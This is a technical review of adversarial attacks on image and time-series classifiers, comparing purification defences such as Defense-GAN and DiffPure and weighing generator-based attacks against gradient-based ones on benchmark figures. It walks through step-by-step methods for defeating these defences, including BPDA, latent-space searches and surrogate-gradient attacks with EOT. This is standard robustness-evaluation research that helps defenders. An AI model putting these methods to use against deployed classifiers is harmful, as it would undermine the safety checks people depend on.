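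Suppose a filter rounds every pixel level to the nearest multiple of ten. A pixel at 123 becomes 120, and a tiny change to the input leaves the output at 120, so the true gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker runs the filter, computes the classifier's gradient at 120 and finds that the loss would rise if the pixel were brighter. The attacker therefore raises the input to 124, then 125, then 126. At 126 the filter outputs 130, so the classifier's input rises by ten levels.

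BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% when it used its approximation of the purifier only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass too failed completely, because that amounts to attacking the classifier without its purifier. PixelDefend combined with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than that classifier alone.

BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, using perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to about 4.0 over the whole digit. BPDA can only show that a defence is weaker than claimed, because an attack that uses approximate gradients may miss errors that a better attack would find. Defense-GAN turned out to have many more errors than BPDA found.

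### Attacking through the generator

Athalye and colleagues had also tried the change of variable x = h(z), with the generator as h. They searched the latent space for a code whose image was close to a given test digit but fooled the classifier. They found one for every digit, with perturbations only about 1.4 times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier. A perfect purifier would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it exactly.

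Yet these images did not fool Defense-GAN itself, because its search was inexact. The search usually ended at a slightly different code, and the classifier often labelled the resulting image correctly.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved this problem in a later revision of their paper. They looked for generated images that would still fool the classifier after a small random change:

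max over z of E[ ℓ( f(G(z) + σ · u), y ) ], with G(z) within the budget around x

Here u is a random direction of length 1, σ sets the size of the change, and ℓ is the highest wrong-class score minus the score of the true class y. The random change stands in for the error in Defense-GAN's search. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the code whose image is closest to the test digit x.
2. Generate the image, add 100 different random changes and average ℓ over them.
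3. Move z to raise the average, with a penalty that grows while the image is outside the budget.
4. Repeat the search several times and submit the generated image with the highest average.

The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA, with the same perturbation budget and the same defence settings of 20,000 steps and 20 starts. With the original settings of 200 steps and 10 starts, accuracy was 5%. A shorter search gives more variable results, so Jalal and colleagues had to try several values of σ.

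The classifier makes mistakes even on images that the generator can produce, and the attacker can search for those images directly. This undermines the assumption behind purification, that adversarial examples lie off the manifold and that returning them to it removes the error. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, notes that attacks that generate a whole image may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no separate perturbation for it to remove.

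### The robust manifold defence

Jalal and colleagues' own defence uses the generator to train the classifier, not to clean its inputs. It looks for pairs of codes that give similar images but different answers:

max over z, z′ of L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ), with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

The limit follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose an image x is within η of G(z), its attacked version x′ is within η of G(z′), and x′ is within ε of x. Then G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier assigns the same label to any two generated images within that distance of each other, no attack of this size can change the label after purification.

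They started from a PGD-trained network, updated it once on 50 such pairs to bring its outputs for each pair closer together, and then ran five more epochs of PGD training. They repeated these last two steps about ten times. More frequent updates on generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts and classify real digits at about chance level.

The table shows accuracy on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD, for two limits on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. All three networks were trained with the smaller limit.

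| Training method | ℓ2 limit 1.5 | ℓ2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Robust manifold defence | 96.26% | 95.21% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs move the network out of a solution that is robust only on its training images. That fits Liu and Hsieh's finding that adversarial training protects training images better than new ones. But the figures in the last row are almost the same at both limits, while the other networks lose 14 and 22 points. Athalye and colleagues consider it a sign of gradient masking when a much larger limit barely helps the attacker. The comparison used only PGD, so the result needs a test with a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.

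### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, revived purification with a stronger generative model. Their method, DiffPure, does not search for a matching image. It adds random noise to the input and has a diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises from 0 to 1. The main CIFAR-10 experiments use t* = 0.1. With a common noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes a perturbation of 8/255 equal to 0.06. The noise is about five times as large and should drown out the perturbation while leaving the main shapes visible.

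Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images. With enough noise the two distributions become almost indistinguishable, but so do those of different classes, such as cats and dogs. A second result gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This bound is lowest at t* = 0, when the defence adds no noise and leaves the image unchanged. The result therefore explains why too much noise is harmful, but it does not show that purification removes the attack.

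DiffPure's original results were better than those of the best adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 65.24% for a network of the same architecture that Gowal and colleagues had trained on diffusion images. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.93%, versus 37.89% for the best comparable network.

DiffPure's advantage was larger against unfamiliar attacks. One test used an ℓ∞-limited attack, an ℓ2-limited attack and StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% accuracy respectively, while DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

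### Why the first tests overstated DiffPure

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through the denoising steps. Backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image to the noisy one. This method needs little memory, but the gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes no errors.

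Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the attack's gradients through a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker backpropagates through a version with few steps, then uses the resulting perturbation against the full defence. Lee and Kim also averaged gradients over 20 random runs at each attack step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

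The next table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. All results use the same classifier architecture. The AutoAttack result with adjoint gradients comes from Nie and colleagues, and the others come from Lee and Kim.

| Attack | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
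| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Better gradients and the choice of attack both mattered. AutoAttack is usually stronger than plain PGD, but it did worse here, possibly because its PGD variants return to the best point found so far. With a random defence, that point may have looked best only because of a lucky draw of noise.

BPDA was the weakest test, even though it had broken PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. The identity function approximates blurring and JPEG compression well because they leave a clean image almost unchanged, but it approximates diffusion purifiers poorly because they alter even clean images considerably. The study also found that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response. They mostly smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction,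 which an attacker can still exploit.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy under Lee and Kim's tests. GDMP, a diffusion method that pulls the purified image towards the input to preserve its content, fell from 75.59% accuracy under BPDA to 24.06%. Its accuracy was 38.44% without the pull and 6.88% with a stronger form of it. The pull raised clean accuracy but presumably preserved the perturbation along with the content. DISCO, which does not use a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

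Later work has confirmed the drop. *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original paper and 51.13% in Lee and Kim's test with the same, larger classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker diffusion purifier that uses only nine steps, few enough to compute the whole gradient. It estimated the purifier's worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD.

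### Does the randomness protect anything?

DiffPure draws random noise when it corrupts the image and again at each denoising step. Nie and colleagues tested a version with deterministic denoising. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence more robust.

It could also mean that randomness makes the defence harder to test, a concern that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also raises. Lee and Kim's results support this reading. They used PGD with EOT to attack both a random sampler, DDPM, and DDIM, a faster sampler usually run without random noise. At the noise level that corresponds to t* = 0.1, accuracy was 44.77% for DDPM and 37.15% for DDIM. At twice that level, it was 50.43% and 51.29%. The gap of 31 points therefore shrank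 to eight at the first level and disappeared at the second. The experiments differed in other details, such as the number of denoising steps, but most of the apparent benefit seems to have come from the weaker attack.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. The nine-step purifier's outputs varied so much that the classifier sometimes misread images it would otherwise have got right. If the system misreads an unattacked image in 2% of runs, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs, and a worst-case count could include that error as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem when testing a different random defence by adding a second count, in which an attack succeeded only if it worked ten times out of ten.

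### The cost of a thorough test

*DiffAttack* (2023), which is unrelated to the transfer attack of the same name described earlier, lists unstable gradients, memory and randomness as obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers. The last two compound each other. Lee and Kim's attack takes 200 steps and averages 20 runs at each, so it needs 4,000 gradients per image. Even with a surrogate that has only five denoising steps, that means 20,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network, and a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold no more than 20 denoising steps. In *Keep It Real*, the attack on the nine-step purifier took two days on two A100 data-centre processors. An earlier attempt with a U-net, a network that turns one image into another, had failed, probably because it could not capture how much the purifier's output varies.

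Because this evaluation takes so much computation, Nie et al. and Lee and Kim both measured robust accuracy on only 512 test images. The standard error is therefore about two percentage points, so the difference between 46.84% and 45.83% is within sampling error. The drop from 70% to 47% is far too large to be chance.

Requiring a lot of computation for an attack might discourage some real attackers, but it doesn't remove the classifier's errors. Athalye and colleagues argue that making each attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. The defence also adds computation for every input, attacked or not. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

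### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier that processes each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10, it kept 55.82% accuracy under their strongest attack, nine points more than DiffPure but ten less than the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture (66.01%). On ImageNet, it kept 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training, although that attack ran for only 20 steps. *Purify++* (2023) also proposes changes to improve the defence, including a better diffusion model, more efficient denoising and closer control of the randomness.

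Nie and colleagues reported that combining adversarial training with a purifier improved robustness under AutoAttack. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, the combination reduced robustness. An adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell from 69.03% on its own to 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and to 52.97% when the purifier used more noise. The purifier may remove details that the classifier relies on, or alter images in ways the classifier wasn't trained on.

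By 2026, defenders had largely accepted the criticism of earlier tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which introduces a purifier, states that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. Its main tests use 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 random runs per step. To save memory, recent evaluations discard most intermediate results and recompute them when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also uses exact gradients to test purifiers based on other generative models.

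*TARO* (2026) deals with purifiers that optimise the image itself, as Defense-GAN optimised its code. One step of such a purifier is

x_(k+1) = x_k − η · ∇φ(x_k)

where φ is a score that a generative model gives to unrealistic images. The derivative of this step is I − η·H, with I the identity and H the matrix of second derivatives of φ. By default, the attacker's software may treat ∇φ as a constant, which drops H and leaves only I. The test then looks like a full white-box attack but is really BPDA with the identity approximation, the weakest attack on DiffPure in the table above.

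A 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks also includes DiffPure among the defences it tests. These attacks don't use DiffPure's gradients, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of its accuracy under a direct attack.

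## How do generated attacks compare with gradient-based ones?

The strongest tests of purifiers optimise a perturbation for each image separately, which takes a lot of computation. A trained generator produces attacks much faster, but it has to use the same weights for every image. This is a handicap when the attacker can inspect the classifier, but may be an advantage otherwise.

### White-box strength

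In *GENADA*, a study of generated attacks on time-series classifiers, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) prove that two errors control how far a generator falls short of the best possible attack. One is the distance between the best perturbations and the closest ones the network could produce with ideal weights. The other is the error left by incomplete training. The proof assumes that a single setting of the weights can bring the output as close as desired to the best perturbation for every input.

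This assumption can fail even in a very simple case. Suppose a perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the classifier's loss rises by

δ² + a·δ

where a is a small number that varies from image to image. The best δ is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. A neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input, so as a passes through zero, the output has to pass through every value between −1 and 1. For some image it is 0, and the loss does not rise at all. PGD from a random starting point has no such problem, because it climbs to 1 or −1, and either raises the loss by about 1. A larger network can switch more abruptly, so that fewer images fall in the gap, but the gap remains.

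GENADA partly avoids this problem. During training, it limits the perturbation with tanh, a smooth function. At test time, it uses the sign function instead, so every input value changes by the full budget. When the input has more than one value, the signs can still mix two patterns. If the best perturbations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a network halfway between them may output (1, −1), which may have no effect.

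A generator can still beat PGD when PGD searches badly, which may explain AdvGAN's lead on MNIST.

### Why robustness tests use AutoAttack

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the classifier is robust or the attack is weak. A generated attack can be weak for many reasons, including the generator's architecture, training data, learning rate, loss weights and training time.

PGD has few settings, but they affect the result. Croce and Hein compared their self-adjusting version with six ordinary ones, covering three step sizes with and without momentum. On 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the self-adjusting version beat the best of the six on 32 with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with Croce and Hein's ratio loss. A tester who picked one step size in advance would often have overestimated robustness. AutoAttack removes these choices, so two testers who run it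 on the same classifier should get nearly the same result.

A generator is also a poor check on gradient masking, because it is trained with gradients that pass through the classifier. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the class scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, gave PGD a usable gradient. A generator trained on the original scores with the same loss would have received almost no signal. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, does not need gradients.

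AutoAttack takes much more computation than running a trained generator. For an image that withstands every attack, AutoAttack runs 100 steps of one PGD variant, 900 of the other, 900 of FAB and up to 5,000 random changes, whereas the generator needs one pass. Adding the generator to the set of attacks does no harm, since an extra attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it.

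### A common test of transfer

Fitting a perturbation closely to each image can be a disadvantage when the attacker can't see the classifier. PGD may exploit a quirk of the surrogate near one image. A generator has too few weights to memorise a quirk for every image, so it must find patterns that work on many images, and some of these may also work on other networks. This is only a plausible explanation. A generator can also learn a weakness that holds for all images but is specific to the surrogate, as the poor transfer of Baluja and Fischer's attacks suggests.

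Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They used 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image), and three methods that clean the image before classifying it (DiffPure, HGD and NRP).

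The gradient-based attacks build on I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start. Its successor, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It keeps a running total of past gradients,

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients at one pixel are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. MI-FGSM's totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so it moves the pixel up three times and ignores what may be a local quirk.

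Later attacks smooth the search further. GRA averages gradients from points around the current image and takes smaller steps where their signs keep flipping. MEF looks for flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. OPS applies many image transformations and random perturbations while computing gradients. DRA instead fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients reflect the distribution of real images.

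GE-AdvGAN brings the same idea to a generator. When AdvGAN trains, the chain rule gives the update to its weights φ as

∇_φ L = (∂x′/∂φ)ᵀ · ∇_x′ L

GE-AdvGAN edits the last factor, the gradient with respect to the attacked image x′. It makes several copies of the attacked image, randomly strengthens or weakens their coarse and fine patterns, and replaces the original gradient with the sign of the gradients on those copies. A generator trained this way should depend less on details that affect only the surrogate. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024) develops gradient editing into a more general framework.

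The next table shows average success rates. The first column is the published average over all 13 models, and the other two are averages of the published scores by group.

| Attack | All 13 models | 7 undefended models, without ResNet-50 | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generation-based** | | | |
| LTP | 75.07% | 87.5% | 52.7% |
| CDTP | 69.64% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| dSVA | 58.52% | 68.9% | 42.1% |
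| GE-AdvGAN | 52.24% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| DiffAttack | 48.19% | 45.2% | 43.6% |
| ADA | 44.05% | 53.5% | 25.2% |
| **Other** | | | |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

All six generation-based attacks beat I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, so a paper that used only those two for comparison could claim a large advance for any of them. The results are mixed against stronger gradient-based attacks. GRA beats every generation-based attack except LTP and CDTP.

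A generator can match most of the specialised transfer attacks, though not the best of them. Only five non-generative attacks have a higher average than LTP, which trains its generator to push the surrogate's mid-level features away from their original values: MEF, DRA, OPS, L2T (76.4%), which learns which image transformations to use, and LL2S (75.6%), which uses a vision transformer as its surrogate. LTP also beats all eight attacks built on several surrogates, the best of which averages 74.1%.

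Weak baselines are a wider problem. Wang and colleagues found that several recent gradient-based attacks did worse than older ones, and attributed this to papers leaving out relevant competitors. Nakka and Alahi's study of NAT has a similar limitation. It compares NAT only with four generators (GAP, CDTP, LTP and BIA), so the large gains it reports don't show how NAT compares with an attack such as OPS.

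### Defended models

LTP's advantage mostly disappears against the defences. Its success rate against the adversarially trained network is 41.1%, compared with 39.7% for I-FGSM. Against randomised smoothing, LTP succeeds 29.4% of the time and I-FGSM 26.2%.

The success rates behind these small differences are inflated because they count every image the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it already misclassified before. ADA, the weakest attack on the adversarially trained network, scores 38.4%, but the model probably misclassified most of those images before the attack. If so, LTP causes errors on only about three images in a hundred, and I-FGSM on about one. The same effect raises every attack's average, so the weakest attacks are weaker than they appear in the table.

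GRA beats LTP on four of the five defences:

| Defence | LTP | GRA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.1% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 29.4% | 43.1% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 69.8% | 75.4% | 92.5% |
| DiffPure | 26.0% | 41.3% | 88.9% |
| HGD | 97.3% | 73.6% | 98.1% |

HGD is the exception, and LTP fools it almost as often as it fools undefended networks. HGD was trained on example perturbations, and LTP's repeated texture may be unlike any of them. The other four defences may remove the texture more easily or be less sensitive to it.

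The ranking of the generators also changes on defended models. GE-AdvGAN fools DiffPure on 45.3% of images and LTP fools it on 26.0%, although LTP is far ahead on undefended networks. Success on undefended networks is therefore a poor guide to success against a defence.

A few scores look odd. For example, ADA fools HGD on only 1.4% of images, while I-FGSM, which is much weaker on undefended networks, fools it on 5.9%. But an error in one score would change an average only slightly. If ADA's true figure for HGD were 40%, its average would rise by three points to 47%, which is still below GE-AdvGAN's.

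### Did every attack use the same surrogate?

Wang and colleagues say that they built attacks on ResNet-50 unless they specify otherwise. Their tables of gradient-based, transformation-based and feature-based attacks repeat this in the caption. The caption for the generation-based attacks names no surrogate, and the scores suggest that several generators used a different one:

| Attack | On ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 |
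|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 51.3% |
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| CDTP | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% |
| dSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 89.4% |

An attack normally does best on the model it was built on. DiffAttack follows that pattern, but GE-AdvGAN, dSVA and ADA all do about 20 points better on VGG-16. The original version of dSVA trains only against vision transformers, which would explain its result, since it would not have trained against either convolutional network. GE-AdvGAN and ADA may have used some other surrogate. LTP's scores are too close to 100% on both networks to show which surrogate it used. Nakka and Alahi used released LTP generators trained against VGG-16, but the benchmark may have used different ones.

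The training data are also unknown. I-FGSM needs only a surrogate and the image it is attacking, whereas a generator also learns from a training set, often all of ImageNet. Part of LTP's lead could come from that extra data or from a better surrogate. The non-generative attacks don't all use the same surrogate either, since DRA fine-tunes its surrogate and LL2S uses a transformer.

Every average includes ResNet-50, although success on the surrogate isn't transfer. Leaving it out lowers the average for I-FGSM from 27.7% to 21.7%, for GRA from 67.9% to 65.4% and for LTP from 75.07% to 73.0%. Leaving out VGG-16 instead also gives 73.0% for LTP. Uncertainty about which surrogate LTP used therefore makes little difference to its average once the surrogate is excluded, but it prevents a clean comparison between training a generator and optimising each image.

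LTP did much worse in Nakka and Alahi's own test, where it had a budget of ten levels and changed only 15.5% of predictions on transformers. In the benchmark, with a budget of 16 levels, it fooled the four transformers on 53.5% to 98.4% of images. The larger budget may not explain the whole gap, because the tests also differ in their victim models and definitions of success. But LTP beat CDTP in both tests, which supports at least that part of the ranking.

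### How many attacks pay for the training?

The source code of Jang and colleagues provides a worked example of training costs. Before attacking a finished classifier, it fine-tunes the generator for 48,000 updates, with ten attack steps in each. The instructions don't give a batch size for CIFAR-10, so suppose it is 128 images. With one classifier gradient per image and step, fine-tuning takes

48,000 × 128 × 10 = 61,440,000 gradients

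Ten-step PGD needs ten gradients per image, so the same computation would cover about 6.1 million images. That is enough to attack each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set 614 times from different random starting points. This estimate excludes the forward and backward passes through the generator.

Attacking more images doesn't make up for the compute used to train this generator. It takes the classifier's gradient as an input at every step, so even after training, each image requires ten gradient computations plus ten passes through the generator. It can be worth using only if its attacks are stronger than PGD's.

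A single-pass generator such as AdvGAN can break even. If training costs C gradients, the attack it replaces costs c per image, and the generator's own pass costs g in the same units, the break-even number of images is

N = C / (c − g)

Suppose a single-pass generator takes the same 61.4 million gradients to train and its own pass costs almost nothing:

| Attack it replaces | Gradients per image | Break-even point |
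|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 6,144,000 images |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 614,400 images |
| PGD, 100 steps from 10 starting points | 1,000 | 61,440 images |

As the gradient-based attack becomes more thorough, the generator looks more efficient by comparison but is less likely to match that attack's success rate. The comparison in the table is only meaningful if the two attacks are about equally strong.

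The case for generators is stronger for transfer attacks. An attack that averages over 20 neighbouring points at each of ten steps needs 200 gradients per image, so the break-even point would be 307,200 images. LTP is competitive with such attacks and needs only one forward pass per image. The benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten but not the number of gradients per step, so its success rates don't reflect this advantage.

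Training can also take much less time than in Jang and colleagues' code. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) calculated that training and using a network took less time than iterative attacks after 608 to 7,956 images. However, the iterative attacks transferred better on average.

Each figure applies only while the classifier stays the same. If the developer retrains the classifier every week, the attacker has to retrain the generator too, whereas PGD needs no preparation. Without retraining, the generator's attacks become transfer attacks on the new version.

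### A comparison on time series

GENADA offers a small direct comparison on classifiers that sort sequences of measurements, rather than images, into two classes. Baronov and colleagues trained each generator to make a fixed classifier give the opposite label, then compared its attacks with those from FGSM and ten-step I-FGSM.

An iterative version applies the generator repeatedly, moving the sequence by at most a fraction of the budget each time. Backpropagating through every step would use a lot of memory, so only the last three steps contribute to the weight updates. Training begins with three steps and adds one per epoch until it reaches the full number.

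The table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed. LSTM is a recurrent network, PatchTST a transformer and ResCNN a convolutional network.

| Data set | Classifier | FGSM | I-FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
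| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

I-FGSM was the strongest attack in six of the nine cases. Averaged over all nine, it changed 79.9% of predictions, while GENADA changed 70.8% and its iterative version 73.7%. The comparison gives the generators an advantage, because each of their figures is the best result from several architectures. In the last row, GENADA's lead is one or two of the 370 test sequences.

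The generators' biggest win was on PowerCons with the LSTM, where I-FGSM changed only 11.3% of predictions and FGSM changed 36.1%. An iterative attack doing worse than its single-step version is a sign of gradient masking, so I-FGSM was probably following poor gradients. A generator has the best chance of beating a per-input search under these conditions. Restarts or a different loss might have let I-FGSM match the generators, but Baronov and colleagues did not report either.

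The GENADA paper describes the method's quality as comparable to that of gradient-based attacks and its speed as much better. The reported timings cover only generating the attacks, and training matters a great deal at this scale. PowerCons has 180 training and 180 test sequences. A single-pass generator needs one classifier gradient per training sequence in each epoch, and the attacks typically levelled off after 10 to 100 epochs, so training takes 1,800 to 18,000 gradients. Running I-FGSM on the whole test set takes 1,800 gradients.

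Baronov and colleagues also tried distillation, which needs fewer gradients. They ran I-FGSM once on every training sequence, saved the perturbations and trained a generator to copy them by minimising

E[ ‖δ_student − δ_teacher‖² + α·‖δ_student‖² ]

The second term, with weight α, keeps the student's perturbations small. After the initial run, training needs no access to the classifier. On Strawberry, which has 613 training sequences, that run takes as much work as attacking 613 new sequences, so the student needs to attack a fairly small number of new sequences before it saves work overall.

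Squared error works poorly when the teacher gives opposite perturbations to similar inputs. If half of the perturbations are 1 and half are −1, the output with the lowest average error is 0, which leaves the input unchanged. More training data cannot fix this if the inputs are almost alike.

Baronov and colleagues trained generators to imitate I-FGSM, a gradient-based attack. They call I-FGSM's success rate a hard upper bound for a generator that copies it perfectly. An imperfect copy can do better, and one type of generator beat I-FGSM on two classifiers for the Strawberry dataset, perhaps because it smoothed out poor choices in individual attacks. On GunPoint, which has only 50 training sequences, weaker generators fell well behind I-FGSM.

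A generator's task is easier with two classes, because each image has only one wrong class. With a thousand classes, the easiest wrong class to reach differs from image to image, and a single network has to learn how to push images toward all of these classes.

### Variety and appearance

A tester could compare the variety of a generator's attacks with that of PGD's by giving both methods the same number of attempts on each image and counting the images on which each fools the model at least once. Nakka and Alahi counted this way for NAT, whose success rate levelled off after about 20 of its 40 generators, but they did not give a gradient-based attack the same number of attempts.

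Wang and colleagues take ADA's low scores on vision transformers as evidence that diverse perturbations bring little benefit there. The benchmark can't show this, because it doesn't include a version of ADA without the diversity term, which might have scored even lower. It also can't establish their view of gradient editing, because it includes GE-AdvGAN but not plain AdvGAN.

There are also few measurements of appearance. Wang and colleagues write that attacks using diffusion models look more natural while remaining effective, but the only scores they give with that claim are success rates. Even for effectiveness, these rates are weak evidence, because DiffAttack's average is about 20 points below GRA's.

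The better evidence comes from experiments with human judges. Song and colleagues' judges favoured a latent search over PGD, but Shaar and colleagues' judges usually noticed the Latent Transfer Attack's changes, so using a generative model does not guarantee that changes will be hard to see.

GENADA's evidence is a set of plotted examples. FGSM and I-FGSM often left visible rapid oscillations in the sequences, but the generator sometimes left artefacts too. Baronov and colleagues report that the generated attack looked smoother in some cases and the gradient-based one was better hidden in others. They suggest adding a discriminator, as AdvGAN does.

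### Choosing an attack for a test

AutoAttack, followed by an attack adapted to the particular defence, is a better starting point than a generator for measuring robust accuracy within a pixel budget. Optimising each image separately is manageable for a test set of 10,000, and a generator would need training before it could attack the first image.

Testing a model against attackers who can't see it calls for several transfer attacks and more than one surrogate, because no attack in the benchmark was strongest against every target. LTP had the highest success rate on Visformer, one of the transformers, at 98.4%. DRA was strongest against the adversarially trained network, at 70.8%, and OPS against DiffPure, at 88.9%. LTP succeeded only about a quarter of the time against DiffPure, so testing with LTP alone would have overstated that defence's strength.

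A latent search is instead suited to finding errors on images that no small perturbation could produce, provided that people check the labels.

A perturbation generator is most useful for attacking one fixed classifier on a very large number of inputs, or when attacks are needed faster than a gradient search can produce them. It can also run as a first pass before PGD, which then only has to attack the images on which the generator failed to fool the classifier within the budget. If the generator succeeds on 80% of images, PGD has 80% less work. On a robust classifier like the one in the MNIST challenge, where AdvGAN left about 93% of images correctly classified, PGD's work would fall by only about 7%.
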